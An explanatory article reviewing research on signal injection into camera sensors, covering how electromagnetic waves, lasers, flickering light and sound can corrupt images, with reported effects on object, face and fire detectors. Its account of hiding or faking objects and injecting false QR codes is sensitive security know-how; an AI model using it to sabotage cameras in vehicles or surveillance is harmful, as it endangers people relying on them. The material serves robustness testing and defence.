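# Signal injection into camera sensors and the robustness testing of vision models

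## How a camera produces the image a model sees

Signal injection uses a physical signal to make a sensor output something other than what it was built to measure. Radio waves, sound or light can make a camera produce a false picture, with stripes, blur, wrong colours or sometimes an object that does not exist. The attacker needs no access to the camera's software. Cars, security cameras and warehouse scanners now pass their pictures straight to a vision model, usually a neural network that labels an image or locates objects in it, so a false picture can lead to a wrong decision.

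Robustness testing measures how well a vision model performs when something disturbs its input. The best-known tests alter finished image files. But a camera performs a long series of conversions to produce an image file, and an outside signal can enter at several of them.

### From light to a number

A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Many cameras have a filter on the chip that blocks infrared and ultraviolet light, because silicon responds to some infrared that people cannot see. A tiny lens over each cell directs light onto the part that can use it, and a colour filter lets through only one range of colours. The light then reaches a photodiode, where each absorbed photon frees an electron. The electrons accumulate during the exposure, which often lasts some tens of milliseconds. Once the cell is full,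 extra light has no effect, and photographers call the pixel overexposed.

The chip does not count electrons directly. It moves them onto a small capacitor and measures how far the voltage shifts. The relation, as the online textbook chapter *Image Sensor Architecture* gives it, is

ΔV = (N × q ÷ capacitance) × g

where N is the number of electrons, q the charge of one electron and g the gain of the circuit that reads the voltage. Modern pixels take two readings, one just before the charge arrives and one just after, and the circuit keeps the difference, which removes much of the noise. An amplifier then enlarges it.

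Next comes digitisation, the conversion of the pixel's analogue voltage into a number by an analogue-to-digital converter. For a converter with b bits and a maximum input of Vmax, the number is roughly

n = (ΔV ÷ Vmax) × (2^b − 1), rounded down.

A 10-bit converter gives a pixel at half the maximum voltage the value 511 on a scale from 0 to 1,023. In one common design, a reference voltage rises steadily while a counter runs, and the count when the reference reaches the pixel's voltage becomes the pixel's value. This step measures only voltage. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) points out that the sensor cannot determine whether a charge came from the photodiodes or from interference picked up on the way.

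The numbers then travel to the processor over a data link, which is a cable or a set of copper traces on a circuit board. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) models cameras that send the raw image row by row, with one data packet for each row.

### CCD and CMOS sensors

Two families of sensor carry out these steps in different places. Both collect charge in silicon photodiodes.

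When an exposure ends in a CCD (charge-coupled device), all the photodiodes release their electrons at once into neighbouring columns of storage cells. These columns shift the charge down one row at a time, and a horizontal register at the bottom shifts it sideways, pixel by pixel, to what is usually a single output amplifier, which converts it to voltage. The analogue front end, a further set of circuits, then cleans up the signal, sets the black level and digitises the result. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical precisions of 10 to 12 bits for consumer CCD cameras and 12 to 14 for professional ones. Each pixel's signal therefore travels a long way in analogue form, and all the signals pass through the same output in a fixed order.

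In a CMOS sensor (short for complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor, the standard technology for making computer chips), each pixel has its own transistors and turns its charge into a voltage inside the pixel. The voltage travels along a wire to a converter at the edge of the grid, which usually serves a whole column. *Imaging From A to D, Part 1*, from Teledyne, which makes both types of sensor, compares the CCD to a grocery store with one checkout open and the column design to a store with more than four thousand, since a sensor 4,096 columns wide can have 4,096 converters.

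In the literature on attacks, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic describe every CMOS pixel as containing a complete measuring unit, including the converter. Such sensors exist, but the textbook chapter, Teledyne and the overview *CMOS image sensors* from the engineering association IEEE all treat column converters as the normal arrangement. In a column design, the analogue voltage travels along wiring before it is converted to a number, so CMOS sensors of this kind also have wiring where interference could alter a pixel's value.

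CMOS sensors cost less than CCDs and have almost entirely replaced them in phones, cars, shops and surveillance cameras. CCDs are still used where image quality justifies the price, for instance in telescopes, microscopes and some industrial and military equipment.

### Shutters and moving parts

In most CMOS cameras, light falls on the sensor continuously because no mechanical shutter opens and closes for each frame. The electronics start a pixel's exposure by draining its charge, and they also control when the exposure ends. A rolling shutter does this row by row. The exposures of neighbouring rows overlap, but the rows must be read out one at a time because pixels in the same column share an analogue-to-digital converter.

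A rolling-shutter camera usually records the top of the frame slightly before the bottom, so a fence photographed from a moving car leans to one side. Indoors, LED lamps that dim by switching on and off very fast can leave bright horizontal bands in the picture. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) take this effect as the starting point for their attack with light in *They See Me Rollin'*.

A global shutter exposes all the pixels at the same moment, so the sensor has to store each pixel's charge or voltage until readout. A CCD already has this storage in its shift registers, but a CMOS sensor needs extra circuitry in every pixel, which Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues judged often too expensive for cheap cameras. Global-shutter CMOS sensors are less unusual than their account suggests, since the IEEE overview mentions one with 25.2 million pixels. A global shutter synchronizes only the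 exposure. Readout still usually goes row by row in a CMOS sensor and pixel by pixel in a CCD, so a disturbance that lasts a fraction of a frame can affect only part of the picture.

Some cameras also move their optics. An optical stabiliser reduces the blur from a shaking hand or a vibrating vehicle. Apple's *Exposure to vibrations, such as those generated by high-power motorcycle engines* describes phones in which a gyroscope senses that the camera has turned and the lens shifts to compensate. Autofocus moves the lens to bring the subject into focus, and some versions use magnetic sensors to hold it there against gravity and vibration. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Poltergeist* that makers add stabilisers with motion sensors to give object detectors sharper images. The image then depends on the motion sensor's readings as well as on light from the scene.

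### From raw values to a colour picture

A photodiode measures how much light arrives but not its colour. Cameras usually solve this with the Bayer pattern, a mosaic of colour filters in repeating blocks of two by two pixels. Each block has one red filter, one blue and two green, because human vision is most sensitive to greenish light. One row of the sensor alternates green and red, and the next alternates blue and green. Each pixel records only one of the three colour values it needs.

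Demosaicing fills in each pixel's other two colours from the neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a red pixel whose four green neighbours read 100, 104, 98 and 102 receives their average, 101, as its green value. The processor identifies a value as red only by its row and column, so rows that arrive in the wrong place produce wrong colours.

Demosaicing is one step in image signal processing, the conversion of raw sensor values into a colour image. The textbook chapter *Camera Signal Processing* gives a typical order, with the warning that manufacturers keep the details to themselves:

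1. The processor subtracts the signal that pixels give in complete darkness. It estimates this from pixels at the edge of the chip that sit under an opaque cover. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe these as identical to ordinary pixels in every other way.
2. It brightens the corners, which receive less light than the centre, and reduces noise, generally by some form of smoothing.
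3. It fills in the missing colours.
4. It corrects the colours and the white balance, then squeezes the range of brightness to suit a screen (tone mapping).
5. It compresses the result.

Manufacturers designed most of this processing for people looking at photographs, and it can discard information a model could use. According to *FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026), demosaicing can create false colours and blur fine patterns, tone mapping can lose detail in shadows and highlights, and heavy sharpening can leave halos around edges. The finished image normally has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels, while a 14-bit raw image has 16,384.

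### The notation

The whole chain fits into one line:

o = C(R(T(s, a)))

Here s is the scene in front of the camera and a is the injected signal, with a = 0 when there is no attack. T is the sensor in a broad sense, covering everything from the lens to the arrival of the raw image at the processor, including the moving parts, readout, digitisation and data link. R is the image signal processing, C is the vision model and o is the model's output. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues write C(R(I)), where I is the raw image. The longer form shows explicitly that the raw image depends on both the scene and whatever else reaches the sensor.

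This description leaves out a dependence between video frames. Image signal processing also produces statistics that set the exposure time and focus for the frames that follow, so T for one frame depends a little on how R processed the frames before it.

### Digital adversarial examples

A digital adversarial example is an image whose stored pixel values someone has altered, usually within a small limit, to make a model err. If x = R(T(s, 0)) is the finished image of an undisturbed scene, the tester looks for a change δ such that C(x + δ) is wrong although x + δ looks much like x to a person. The search is efficient when the tester has full access to the model. The tester computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

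The budget keeps the exercise meaningful, since anyone can fool a model by replacing the picture altogether. Two budgets are standard. The first limits the largest change to any pixel value:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε set to 8 levels out of 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may move that far at once. The second limits the total squared change, or more exactly its square root:

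√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ ε

This budget allows large changes to a few values or small changes to many. Changing 100 values by 8 levels each uses as much of the budget as changing a single value by 80. The perturbation set is all the altered images that the budget allows for a given clean image, and a model counts as robust on that image if it answers correctly for all of them.

Such a test starts at the finished image. T and R have already run once on an undisturbed scene, and only C runs again, so the test leaves out any effect a signal has on the earlier stages. The reason for testing this way is practical. As Li and Li observe, researchers train and evaluate most vision models on finished colour images, largely because the big public collections, such as ImageNet and COCO, consist of them. Some attacks act before the image is finished. In the conference slides for *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji's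 group sorted previous work by what it alters: the pixels of the digital image, the objects in the scene (with stickers or patterns), or the light that enters the camera.

### Measures of success and failure

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true object's box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

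Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a street scene contains ten cars and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. If an attack hides three of the six detected cars, recall falls to 0.3, while precision falls only to 0.6. An attack that makes the detector report cars that aren't there lowers precision and can leave recall unchanged.

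Both figures also depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision avoids the need to choose a single confidence threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this area over all the kinds of object. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The score still depends a good deal on the required overlap. mAP50 accepts a box with at least 50 per cent overlap, whereas plain mAP usually averages over thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent. Li and Li report an mAP of 24.4 and an mAP50 of 47.2 for the same detector on raw low-light photographs.

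Attack success rate is a cruder measure, which Zhang, Cheung and colleagues define as the proportion of images that lead to a failure in the model's task. It means little unless the reader knows what the experimenters counted as a failure (one missed car, or all of them) and whether they excluded images that the model already got wrong without an attack. Of the five earlier studies of electromagnetic injection that Zhang, Cheung and colleagues tabulate, three report a success rate and two report a loss of performance. Some papers give the loss as an absolute difference and others as a percentage drop, so a fall in mAP from 0.50 to 0.40 may be reported as ten points or as 20 per cent.

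## What counts as a signal injection attack on a sensor

In the notation o = C(R(T(s, a))), an attacker can interfere with a vision model's input at three points. A sticker on a stop sign changes the scene s, and the camera photographs the altered sign correctly. A digital adversarial example changes the finished image that R produces. Signal injection adds the signal a, so the sensor's output no longer matches the scene in front of it.

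Microphones give a clearer example than cameras. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, pointed a laser at smart speakers and phones and varied its brightness to follow the audio of a voice command. The microphones responded to the light as if it were sound, and voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri carried out commands sent from up to 110 metres away. If the attackers had shouted through a window instead, few researchers would call it signal injection, because the microphone would have picked up a real sound.

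With cameras the line is harder to draw, since light is both the thing a camera measures and one of the attacker's tools.

### Three definitions

These attacks have been called injection, spoofing, intentional interference and induction attacks, among other names. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, collected these names and settled on "out-of-band signal injection". They define this as an attack in which an adversary manipulates an interface not meant for communication, causing the digitised value to differ from the true physical property.

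Several related attacks don't count as signal injection. Side-channel attacks only read information from a device's stray emissions. Holding a flame to a thermometer changes the temperature itself. Forging a tyre-pressure sensor's radio message, or drowning out GPS with a stronger signal, uses a channel meant to receive signals. Cryptography can protect such digital messages, but nothing can authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity to a voltage, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen based their category on that lack of authentication.

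The second definition comes from Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2020 paper for sensor designers. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security.) Their term is "transduction attack", and they write it as

y = f(x, n + a′)

where y is the sensor's output, x the real physical stimulus, n the ordinary noise that reaches each component and a′ the extra noise the attacker adds at each one. Between the attacker and a component there is usually some accidental converter, such as a wire that acts as an antenna. The attacker's aim is to bring y close to a value of their own choosing.

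The type of signal does not matter. Infrared light aimed at a sensor that measures with infrared counts, and so do radio waves aimed at a microphone. Yan and colleagues exclude interference with sensor data that is already digital. Like Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, they also exclude changes to the measured quantity. For example, a hair dryer aimed at a thermometer produces a misleading reading, but the air around the sensor really is that warm, so improving the sensor would not help.

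Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, start from what a sensor is for. The intended relation between stimulus and output is the "in-band mapping", and any other relation is out-of-band. They divide the out-of-band ones in two:

- An *out-of-range* vulnerability involves the right kind of physical signal at a strength or frequency outside the design limits. Microphones that pick up ultrasound are one example. Another is a light sensor under a beam so bright that its output sticks at the maximum.
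- A *cross-field* vulnerability involves a different kind of physical signal altogether, such as light on a microphone or radio waves on a camera's wiring.

Their category is wider than signal injection in one respect. It includes signals that leak out of a sensor, and therefore some eavesdropping.

Xiao and colleagues complain that earlier work used "out-of-band" inconsistently, and an attack on medical infusion pumps supports their complaint. These pumps count drops of medicine with an infrared beam and a detector. Researchers blinded the detector with an infrared laser, so the pump miscounted. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen call this out-of-band because the detector was never supposed to receive light from outside the pump. Yan and colleagues call it in-band because the laser and the pump's own beam share a frequency range, and *Sensor Security* (2022), another survey, uses the same criterion.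 Xiao and colleagues call it out-of-band because the laser is too strong. All of them regard it as an attack on the sensor but disagree about the label.

### Where the signal takes effect in a camera

Yan and colleagues also sort attacks by whether the signal enters before or after the transducer, the part that turns the physical stimulus into electricity. In a camera, the transducer is the grid of photodiodes. In their paper on CCD sensors, Köhler and colleagues classify lasers and light timed to a rolling shutter as acting before the transducer, and their own electromagnetic attack as acting after it.

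Two categories are too few for cameras, because the damage to the picture depends on the stage involved. Four entry points cover the published attacks:

- *Optics.* Light comes in through the lens and adds to the charge that the photodiodes collect.
- *Moving parts.* Sound disturbs the motion sensor that controls a stabiliser, so the lens moves when it should not and the picture blurs.
- *Analogue readout.* Radio waves induce a voltage that adds to the pixels' own signal before the converter reads it.
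- *Data link.* Radio waves corrupt the numbers on their way to the processor.

The entry point is the stage where the signal takes effect, which may differ from the place where it gets in. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of wiring that pick up electromagnetic interference: analogue traces, digital data lines and power cables. Attackers have injected signals into cameras through all three.

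Signal injection into a camera can occur before or after digitisation. Light through the lens and interference with analogue readout act before the image is digitised, and interference with the stabiliser acts before the motion sensor's signal is digitised. An attack on the data link alters pixels that are already digital, so a definition limited to interference before digitisation would exclude it. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) held an electromagnetic probe at each of three positions along a small camera system while shielding the other two. Purple stripes appeared only when the probe was over the line that carries the image to the processor. The processor discards rows that arrive damaged, and the missing rows spoil the colours further down the picture.

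A strict reading of the 2020 definition of a transduction attack excludes *GlitchHiker*, even though Chen Yan and Wenyuan Xu co-wrote both papers. The 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues avoids this exclusion by treating the circuit that reads voltages on a data link as 0s and 1s as a special form of analogue-to-digital converter. On this view, the interference always comes before some conversion. This is physically correct, but it obscures a difference that matters when testing vision models. Interference with analogue readout shifts pixel values, while an error on the data link can remove an entire row.

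Attacks on CMOS cameras may not always work through the data link. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue in a CMOS camera's images without losing any data packets. They think the interference probably reached the pixel signals before digitisation. The evidence is indirect, since the antenna was about five centimetres from the data cable and they leave the mechanism to future work.

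Attacks on the data link also resemble *fault injection*, which usually means disturbing a processor to cause an error that reveals an encryption key or skips a security check. According to the 2026 survey, fault injection causes discrete errors that break a security mechanism, whereas signal injection alters a system's behaviour within a seemingly normal range. A dropped row looks rather like a discrete error, and an earlier attack on the same type of camera link was called fault injection. According to the *GlitchHiker* paper, the attackers had to connect physically to the link to carry out that earlier attack.

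### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to some difficult examples. A few verdicts are explicit in the papers, and the rest follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | Out-of-band signal injection (2020) | Transduction attack (2020) | Out-of-band vulnerability (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a road sign | No | No | No |
| Picture projected onto the road | No | No | No |
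| Visible laser that blinds the camera | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infrared laser aimed at the lens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp that flickers to exploit a rolling shutter | No | Yes | Unclear |
| False laser returns sent to a LiDAR | No | Yes | No |
| Sound that misleads a stabiliser's motion sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radio waves that corrupt the data link | Unclear | No | Yes |

The sticker may well fool the vision model, but the camera records it correctly. Xiao and colleagues exclude such physical adversarial examples because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. A picture projected onto the road is excluded for the same reason, since the light really is on the road. A projector aimed into the lens is different because reflections between the glass surfaces can put a shape in the image that corresponds to nothing in the scene. The *GlitchHiker* paper counts lens reflections among the known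 weaknesses of cameras. The hair dryer example suggests a rough check for such cases, which is whether a second camera of a different make, beside the first but out of the beam, would record the same thing. It would record the sticker and the picture on the road, but probably not the shape caused by reflections.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen count infrared and ultraviolet light as out-of-band for an ordinary camera, but they exclude visible light because the camera is supposed to record it. A visible laser and an invisible one can both leave a white patch where a pedestrian should be. A vision model receives the same kind of damaged picture in both cases, so this distinction is of little use for testing models.

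A hostile flickering lamp exploits the same banding that ordinary dimmed LEDs cause by accident. All three definitions concern adversaries, so they would treat the two differently. The framework of Xiao and colleagues is also harder to apply here, because the lamp's colour and brightness can both be normal. Only the flicker is too fast for the camera to follow, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the light out-of-range.

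LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who sends a pulse back at the right moment can make the sensor report an object that is not there. Xiao and colleagues class this attack as in-band because the LiDAR is receiving the kind of pulse it was designed to receive. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave it out for a similar reason and add that the attacker's pulse must arrive before the true reflection. They still call it a signal injection attack, and say they need the term "out-of-band" to distinguish the attacks they cover from this one. An attack on a LiDAR's circuits with radio waves, by contrast, is cross-field and falls within the systematisation by Xiao and colleagues.

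In the stabiliser's case, the image sensor correctly records the light that reaches it, but the lens has moved in response to a false report of motion. As Xiao and colleagues explain, a stabiliser that corrects for movement that never happened causes shake instead of removing it. If "the sensor" means only the chip, the attack is on the motion sensor and the blurred picture is a side effect. If it means everything from the lens to the raw image, as T does, the attack is an injection into the camera.

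The broad definition of signal injection is the most useful for testing vision models. It covers any physical signal that falsifies the sensor's output, whether or not the signal is out-of-band and whether it acts before or after digitisation. Under this definition, everything in the table counts except the sticker and the picture on the road.

### What researchers assume about the attacker

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows, what they can reach, how close they can get and what they want. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour their own attacks, which can make an attack look more practical than it is.

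Most studies assume that the attacker can examine an identical device in advance. Köhler and colleagues assume the attacker has a datasheet and a spare unit, and *GlitchHiker* assumes the attacker knows the camera's model. In their 2026 paper on detecting attacks, Zhang and colleagues assume detailed knowledge of the data protocol, which is sensible because it tests the defence harder. The knowledge required also depends on the attacker's aim. According to the 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues, disrupting a system takes only approximate knowledge, while forcing it into a chosen state takes exact knowledge of when it samples its input. Blinding a camera with a laser takes hardly any knowledge, because every light sensor has a maximum level of light it can measure.

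The attacker normally cannot open the device or change its software. But the *GlitchHiker* paper allows the attacker a moment beside an unattended vehicle or surveillance camera to place a small device on or near it. Attacks that use light need a clear line of sight, unlike electromagnetic attacks.

Access also includes feedback. The attackers in *Light Commands* could watch the smart speaker's indicator lights to see whether it had accepted a command. Attackers of cameras usually cannot see the image they are corrupting. Köhler and colleagues consider this the most realistic assumption, but it means their attacker cannot synchronise the signal with the readout. As a result, an injected pattern lands in an unpredictable part of the frame, is sometimes split across two frames, and has the wrong colours.

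The electromagnetic attacks on cameras work at close range, up to 30 centimetres in *GlitchHiker* and 5 to 20 centimetres in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues give a maximum of 7.7 metres for sound against motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors, and more than 10 metres for lasers against optical sensors. Yan and colleagues gave range little weight in their threat model, reasoning that an attacker can extend it with a stronger signal at extra cost. The measured distances are the better guide, because a survey by Jiang and colleagues six years later found that most electromagnetic attacks still depended on physical access or proximity, and that claims about longer range with better equipment were largely unverified.

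Attacks are usually divided by goal into denial of service, which leaves the sensor's output unusable, and spoofing, which makes it plausible but false. For cameras, the *GlitchHiker* paper describes the effect on the vision model, where an attack can hide an object, create one or make the model mistake one object for another. Its main experiments are untargeted, so hiding any object counts as a success. Hiding one particular pedestrian is harder, and a success rate from untargeted trials does not measure how often an attacker would manage it.

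## Electromagnetic interference with camera circuits

A radio wave that passes a piece of metal pushes the electrons in it back and forth, which creates a small alternating voltage. Engineers shape antennas to maximize this effect, but the many cables and copper circuit-board traces in a camera also pick up some of the wave. Each conductor responds most strongly at certain frequencies, which depend on its length, its shape and the parts connected to it.

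The 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues treats the voltage on a disturbed wire as a sum. With the letters adapted to the notation used so far, it is

V(t) = V₀(t) + H(a(t))

where V₀ is the voltage the wire should carry, a is the attacker's signal, and H stands for everything that happens to that signal on its way to the wire. H depends on the distance, the angle of the antenna, the material of the camera's case and the layout of the circuit, so a result from one camera may not carry over to another. Köhler and colleagues tested two CCD cameras, and one reacted to a wide range of frequencies while the other reacted only to a small range.

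Most electronic products must pass electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check whether ordinary interference disturbs them. Passing these tests doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. Ren and colleagues disturbed all 15 commercial CCD cameras they tried. The survey adds that energy-saving electronics run on lower voltages, so a disturbance of a given size affects them more.

### The same disturbance at different stages

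The effect of interference on the picture depends on whether it arrives before or after digitisation. Before digitisation, even weak interference changes the picture slightly, and stronger interference changes it more. For example, the 10-bit converter described earlier gives a pixel at half the maximum voltage the value 511. If interference adds a twentieth of the maximum voltage just before conversion, the value becomes 562. If it adds a tenth, the value becomes 613.

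A digital wire carries only high and low voltages, which stand for 1 and 0. A weak disturbance has no effect, because the receiver still reads a high voltage as high. A disturbance strong enough to push the voltage across the threshold between the two makes the receiver read the wrong digit. In 10-bit binary, 511 is 0111111111, and an error in the first digit turns it into 1,023, the brightest value possible. Such a pixel seldom reaches the picture, though. The link studied in *GlitchHiker* (Jiang et al.) sends check digits with each row, and the processor discards any row with too many errors. Interference with such a link therefore either has no effect on the picture or removes a whole row.

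The number of converters also matters. According to the survey, an attacker may have to influence thousands of converters to add a pattern to a CMOS image before digitisation. The data link, however, carries all the digitised values to a single receiver. In a CCD, the analogue signals from all the pixels usually pass through one converter, which probably explains why the most precise attacks so far are on CCD cameras.

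### Changing brightness and colour in a CCD

Köhler and colleagues expected trouble in a CCD because of its long analogue path and single output, and because an amplifier enlarges whatever arrives there. They write the brightness of a pixel as

Y = α(C + M)

where C is the charge from the scene, M is the part that interference adds, and α is the gain of the amplifier. Cameras raise the gain in dim light, which also enlarges M. The effect has a limit, because at the highest gain setting the camera's ordinary noise already drove some pixels to the maximum and the attack could not brighten them further.

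Because the pixels arrive in a fixed order, a signal that changes as fast as the camera reads them can alter individual pixels. The team put each camera in a dark shielded box, so anything in the image other than noise had to come from the attack. With the antenna three centimetres away, they injected a computer security conference's banner, including its skyline, into an otherwise black frame. Google's image recognition service read the lettering correctly. They also injected random noise that a person could hardly see but that stopped software from reading barcodes.

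Two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a surveillance camera) showed no comparable effect. Köhler and colleagues took this as support for their explanation, but added that other electromagnetic attacks on CMOS sensors might still work.

Ren and colleagues showed in *GhostShot* that an attacker can darken pixels as well as brighten them, so the earlier model is wrong to assume that M can only be positive. An alternating voltage is negative half of the time, and a pixel that reaches the converter while the voltage is negative comes out darker than it should. An unmodulated wave therefore leaves alternating light and dark stripes across the picture, because successive pixels reach the converter at different points in the wave's cycle.

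Interference can change colour in a similar way, because neighbouring pixels in a row sit behind different colour filters. Raising the voltage for each red pixel and lowering it for each green one makes the row redder. By controlling each row, Ren and colleagues could produce any hue, though only in saturated colours. They could inject a grey pattern or a coloured one, but not both at once.

They tested nine analogue surveillance cameras and six digital cameras, all in their original metal cases. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attack could raise brightness by up to 156 levels and lower it by up to 138 on the most susceptible analogue camera, compared with 41 and 34 on the least susceptible digital one. Colour injection worked on all 15 cameras, but the results list no working range for grey patterns on five of the six digital cameras, so the claim that the attack can inject any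 grey or colour image into 15 cameras is somewhat too broad.

Unlike the earlier attack, this one did not need a dark scene. It could add 127 levels of brightness against a black background, remove 123 against an almost white one, and do both against backgrounds in between.

### What the injected pictures did to models

Ren and colleagues ran four case studies with computer vision systems. All four used the same analogue surveillance camera, which filmed pictures on a monitor with the antenna seven centimetres away.

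The medical study used a model for detecting cancer in tissue images. The team injected cancerous features into 100 healthy samples and used stripes to cover the cancerous features in 100 cancerous samples. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.40, and recall from 0.59 to 0.33. The model was not very good even before the attack, since guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on such a balanced set. But the drop below 0.5 means that the attack pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than just adding confusion.

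The fire-detection tests used two models and two collections of images, again with 100 pictures of each kind. Accuracy fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 to between 0.15 and 0.21. The published precision and recall imply that the models raised false alarms on roughly 70 to 80 of every 100 pictures without a fire. They also missed at least 89 of every 100 real fires. These losses, the largest in the paper, came from attacks designed to cause such errors, which injected flames into half of the pictures and stripes into the other half.

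In the third study, the team injected false QR codes that encoded a short text, a picture and a script. They tested the codes on more than ten scanning systems, all of which decoded them as intended.

Finally, the team injected cars and people into 60 dark scenes and ran three object detectors: Mask R-CNN and two versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. The detectors found the false cars in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases and the false people every time. In a sense, these detections were correct, because the pictures did contain the shapes that the detectors recognised.

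People had trouble identifying the falsified images too. Forty volunteers looked at a mixture of real and falsified pictures, knowing that some were false, and judged 58 per cent of them correctly. They missed 85 per cent of the falsified cell images. They missed 39 per cent of the falsified QR codes, but also called 56 per cent of the genuine codes false. The team had chosen patterns that matched the image backgrounds, so these results were close to the best case for an attacker.

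### Lost rows and coloured stripes in CMOS cameras

Owners of phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi computers complained of purple stripes across their pictures long before anyone studied the problem as an attack. Some suspected electromagnetic interference. Jiang and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could cause the stripes on purpose, and worked out where they come from.

The data link sends each bit as opposite voltages on a pair of wires, and the receiver reads only the difference between them, so interference that adds the same voltage to both wires cancels out. But when the team measured the wires during an attack, the interference was unequal, so part of it remained in the difference and caused errors.

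On the Raspberry Pi, the processor writes the next good row in place of a discarded one. The team confirmed this with the engineers who wrote the software. They also found that raw image files recorded during an attack were smaller than expected, which is consistent with missing rows.

One missing row would hardly matter if it left only a thin gap. The trouble is that the rows of the Bayer pattern alternate, and the processor tells them apart only by position. After one row goes missing, every later row moves up by one place, and the processor applies the wrong pattern to it:

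- In a green-red row, it now treats the green values as blue and the red values as green.
- In a blue-green row, it treats the blue values as green and the green values as red.

A leaf might have a green value of 120 and red and blue values of 40. Below the missing row, the processor assigns it red and blue values of 120 and a green value of 40, so the leaf turns purple. Green values are usually the highest in raw images, so most scenes turn purple or magenta. On a colour test chart, green patches became purple and red patches became green, while white, grey and black patches did not change.

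The false colours continue down the picture until another row is lost. The pattern then lines up again and the colours return to normal, leaving a stripe between the two lost rows. Only an odd number of consecutive lost rows has this effect. If two neighbouring rows are lost together, the rows below move up two places and keep their proper colours. Because the rule is simple, researchers can also reproduce the stripes in software.

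Lost rows cause a second, less obvious fault. When too few rows arrive to fill a frame, the bottom of the processor's memory still holds rows from an earlier frame, so the picture combines two moments. Nobody would notice a handful of lost rows, but if many are lost, the camera can show part of a scene that has already changed.

### Success rates for object and face detection

The attack worked on all eight CMOS systems that Jiang and colleagues tried. Three were exposed development boards, and five were sealed products: two dashcams, an indoor security camera, an access-control terminal with face recognition, and a smartphone.

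To test object detection, the team displayed 100 pictures from a collection of driving scenes on a monitor and filmed them with the Raspberry Pi camera and both dashcams. They injected one stripe of varying position and width and ran four detectors on the results. The table gives the average percentage of images affected.

| Detector | Any change | Object hidden | Object created | Object altered |
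|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 16.5 |
| YOLO v4 | 85.7 | 69.4 | 50.9 | 23.4 |
| YOLO v5 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5 | 91.5 | 80.4 | 42.4 |

Later papers, including Zhang and colleagues' paper on simulation, often cite a success rate of 81 to 99.3 per cent for this attack. Those are the lowest and highest rates for any pair of camera and detector, and an image counted as a success if the attack hid, created or altered at least one object in it.

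The tables also lack a baseline showing how often detections changed without an attack. Two undisturbed photographs of the same screen differ slightly, so a detector may report a low-confidence object in one and not in the other. This variation can hardly account for all of a rate above 80 per cent, but it could account for part of it, especially with a detector that reports many low-confidence objects.

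Face detection was somewhat harder to disrupt. The team tested 100 pictures with three other cameras and two face detectors, and counted any change in the number of detected faces as a success. The average success rates for the two detectors were 80.4 and 76.3 per cent. The attack hid a face in 63.4 per cent of images and created one in 15.0 per cent.

More stripes made little difference. In one test, a single stripe succeeded 93.1 per cent of the time and ten stripes 97.3 per cent.

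The team also produced a few targeted examples under ideal conditions, including a hidden truck and a traffic light that the detector misidentified as a stop sign. Even then, the camera's changing exposure caused small differences between the predicted and real colours, which could lead to an unintended result.

### Rainbow bands on a CMOS sensor

In their study of rainbow artifacts, Zhang and colleagues used the same model of sensor, also attached to a Raspberry Pi, but got translucent coloured bands with no missing rows. They could make the bands denser or sparser by changing the signal.

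The researchers displayed 93 street scenes on a high-resolution screen, photographed them with and without the attack, and marked the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand. They then ran six detectors on the photographs: the four YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each table cell shows the score without the attack, followed by the score with it.

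| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.753 → 0.628 | 0.719 → 0.513 | 0.775 → 0.632 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.736 → 0.810 | 0.750 → 0.555 | 0.797 → 0.684 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.745 → 0.667 | 0.774 → 0.607 | 0.820 → 0.672 |
| YOLO11 | 0.784 → 0.678 | 0.709 → 0.550 | 0.774 → 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.501 → 0.492 | 0.742 → 0.735 | 0.832 → 0.793 |
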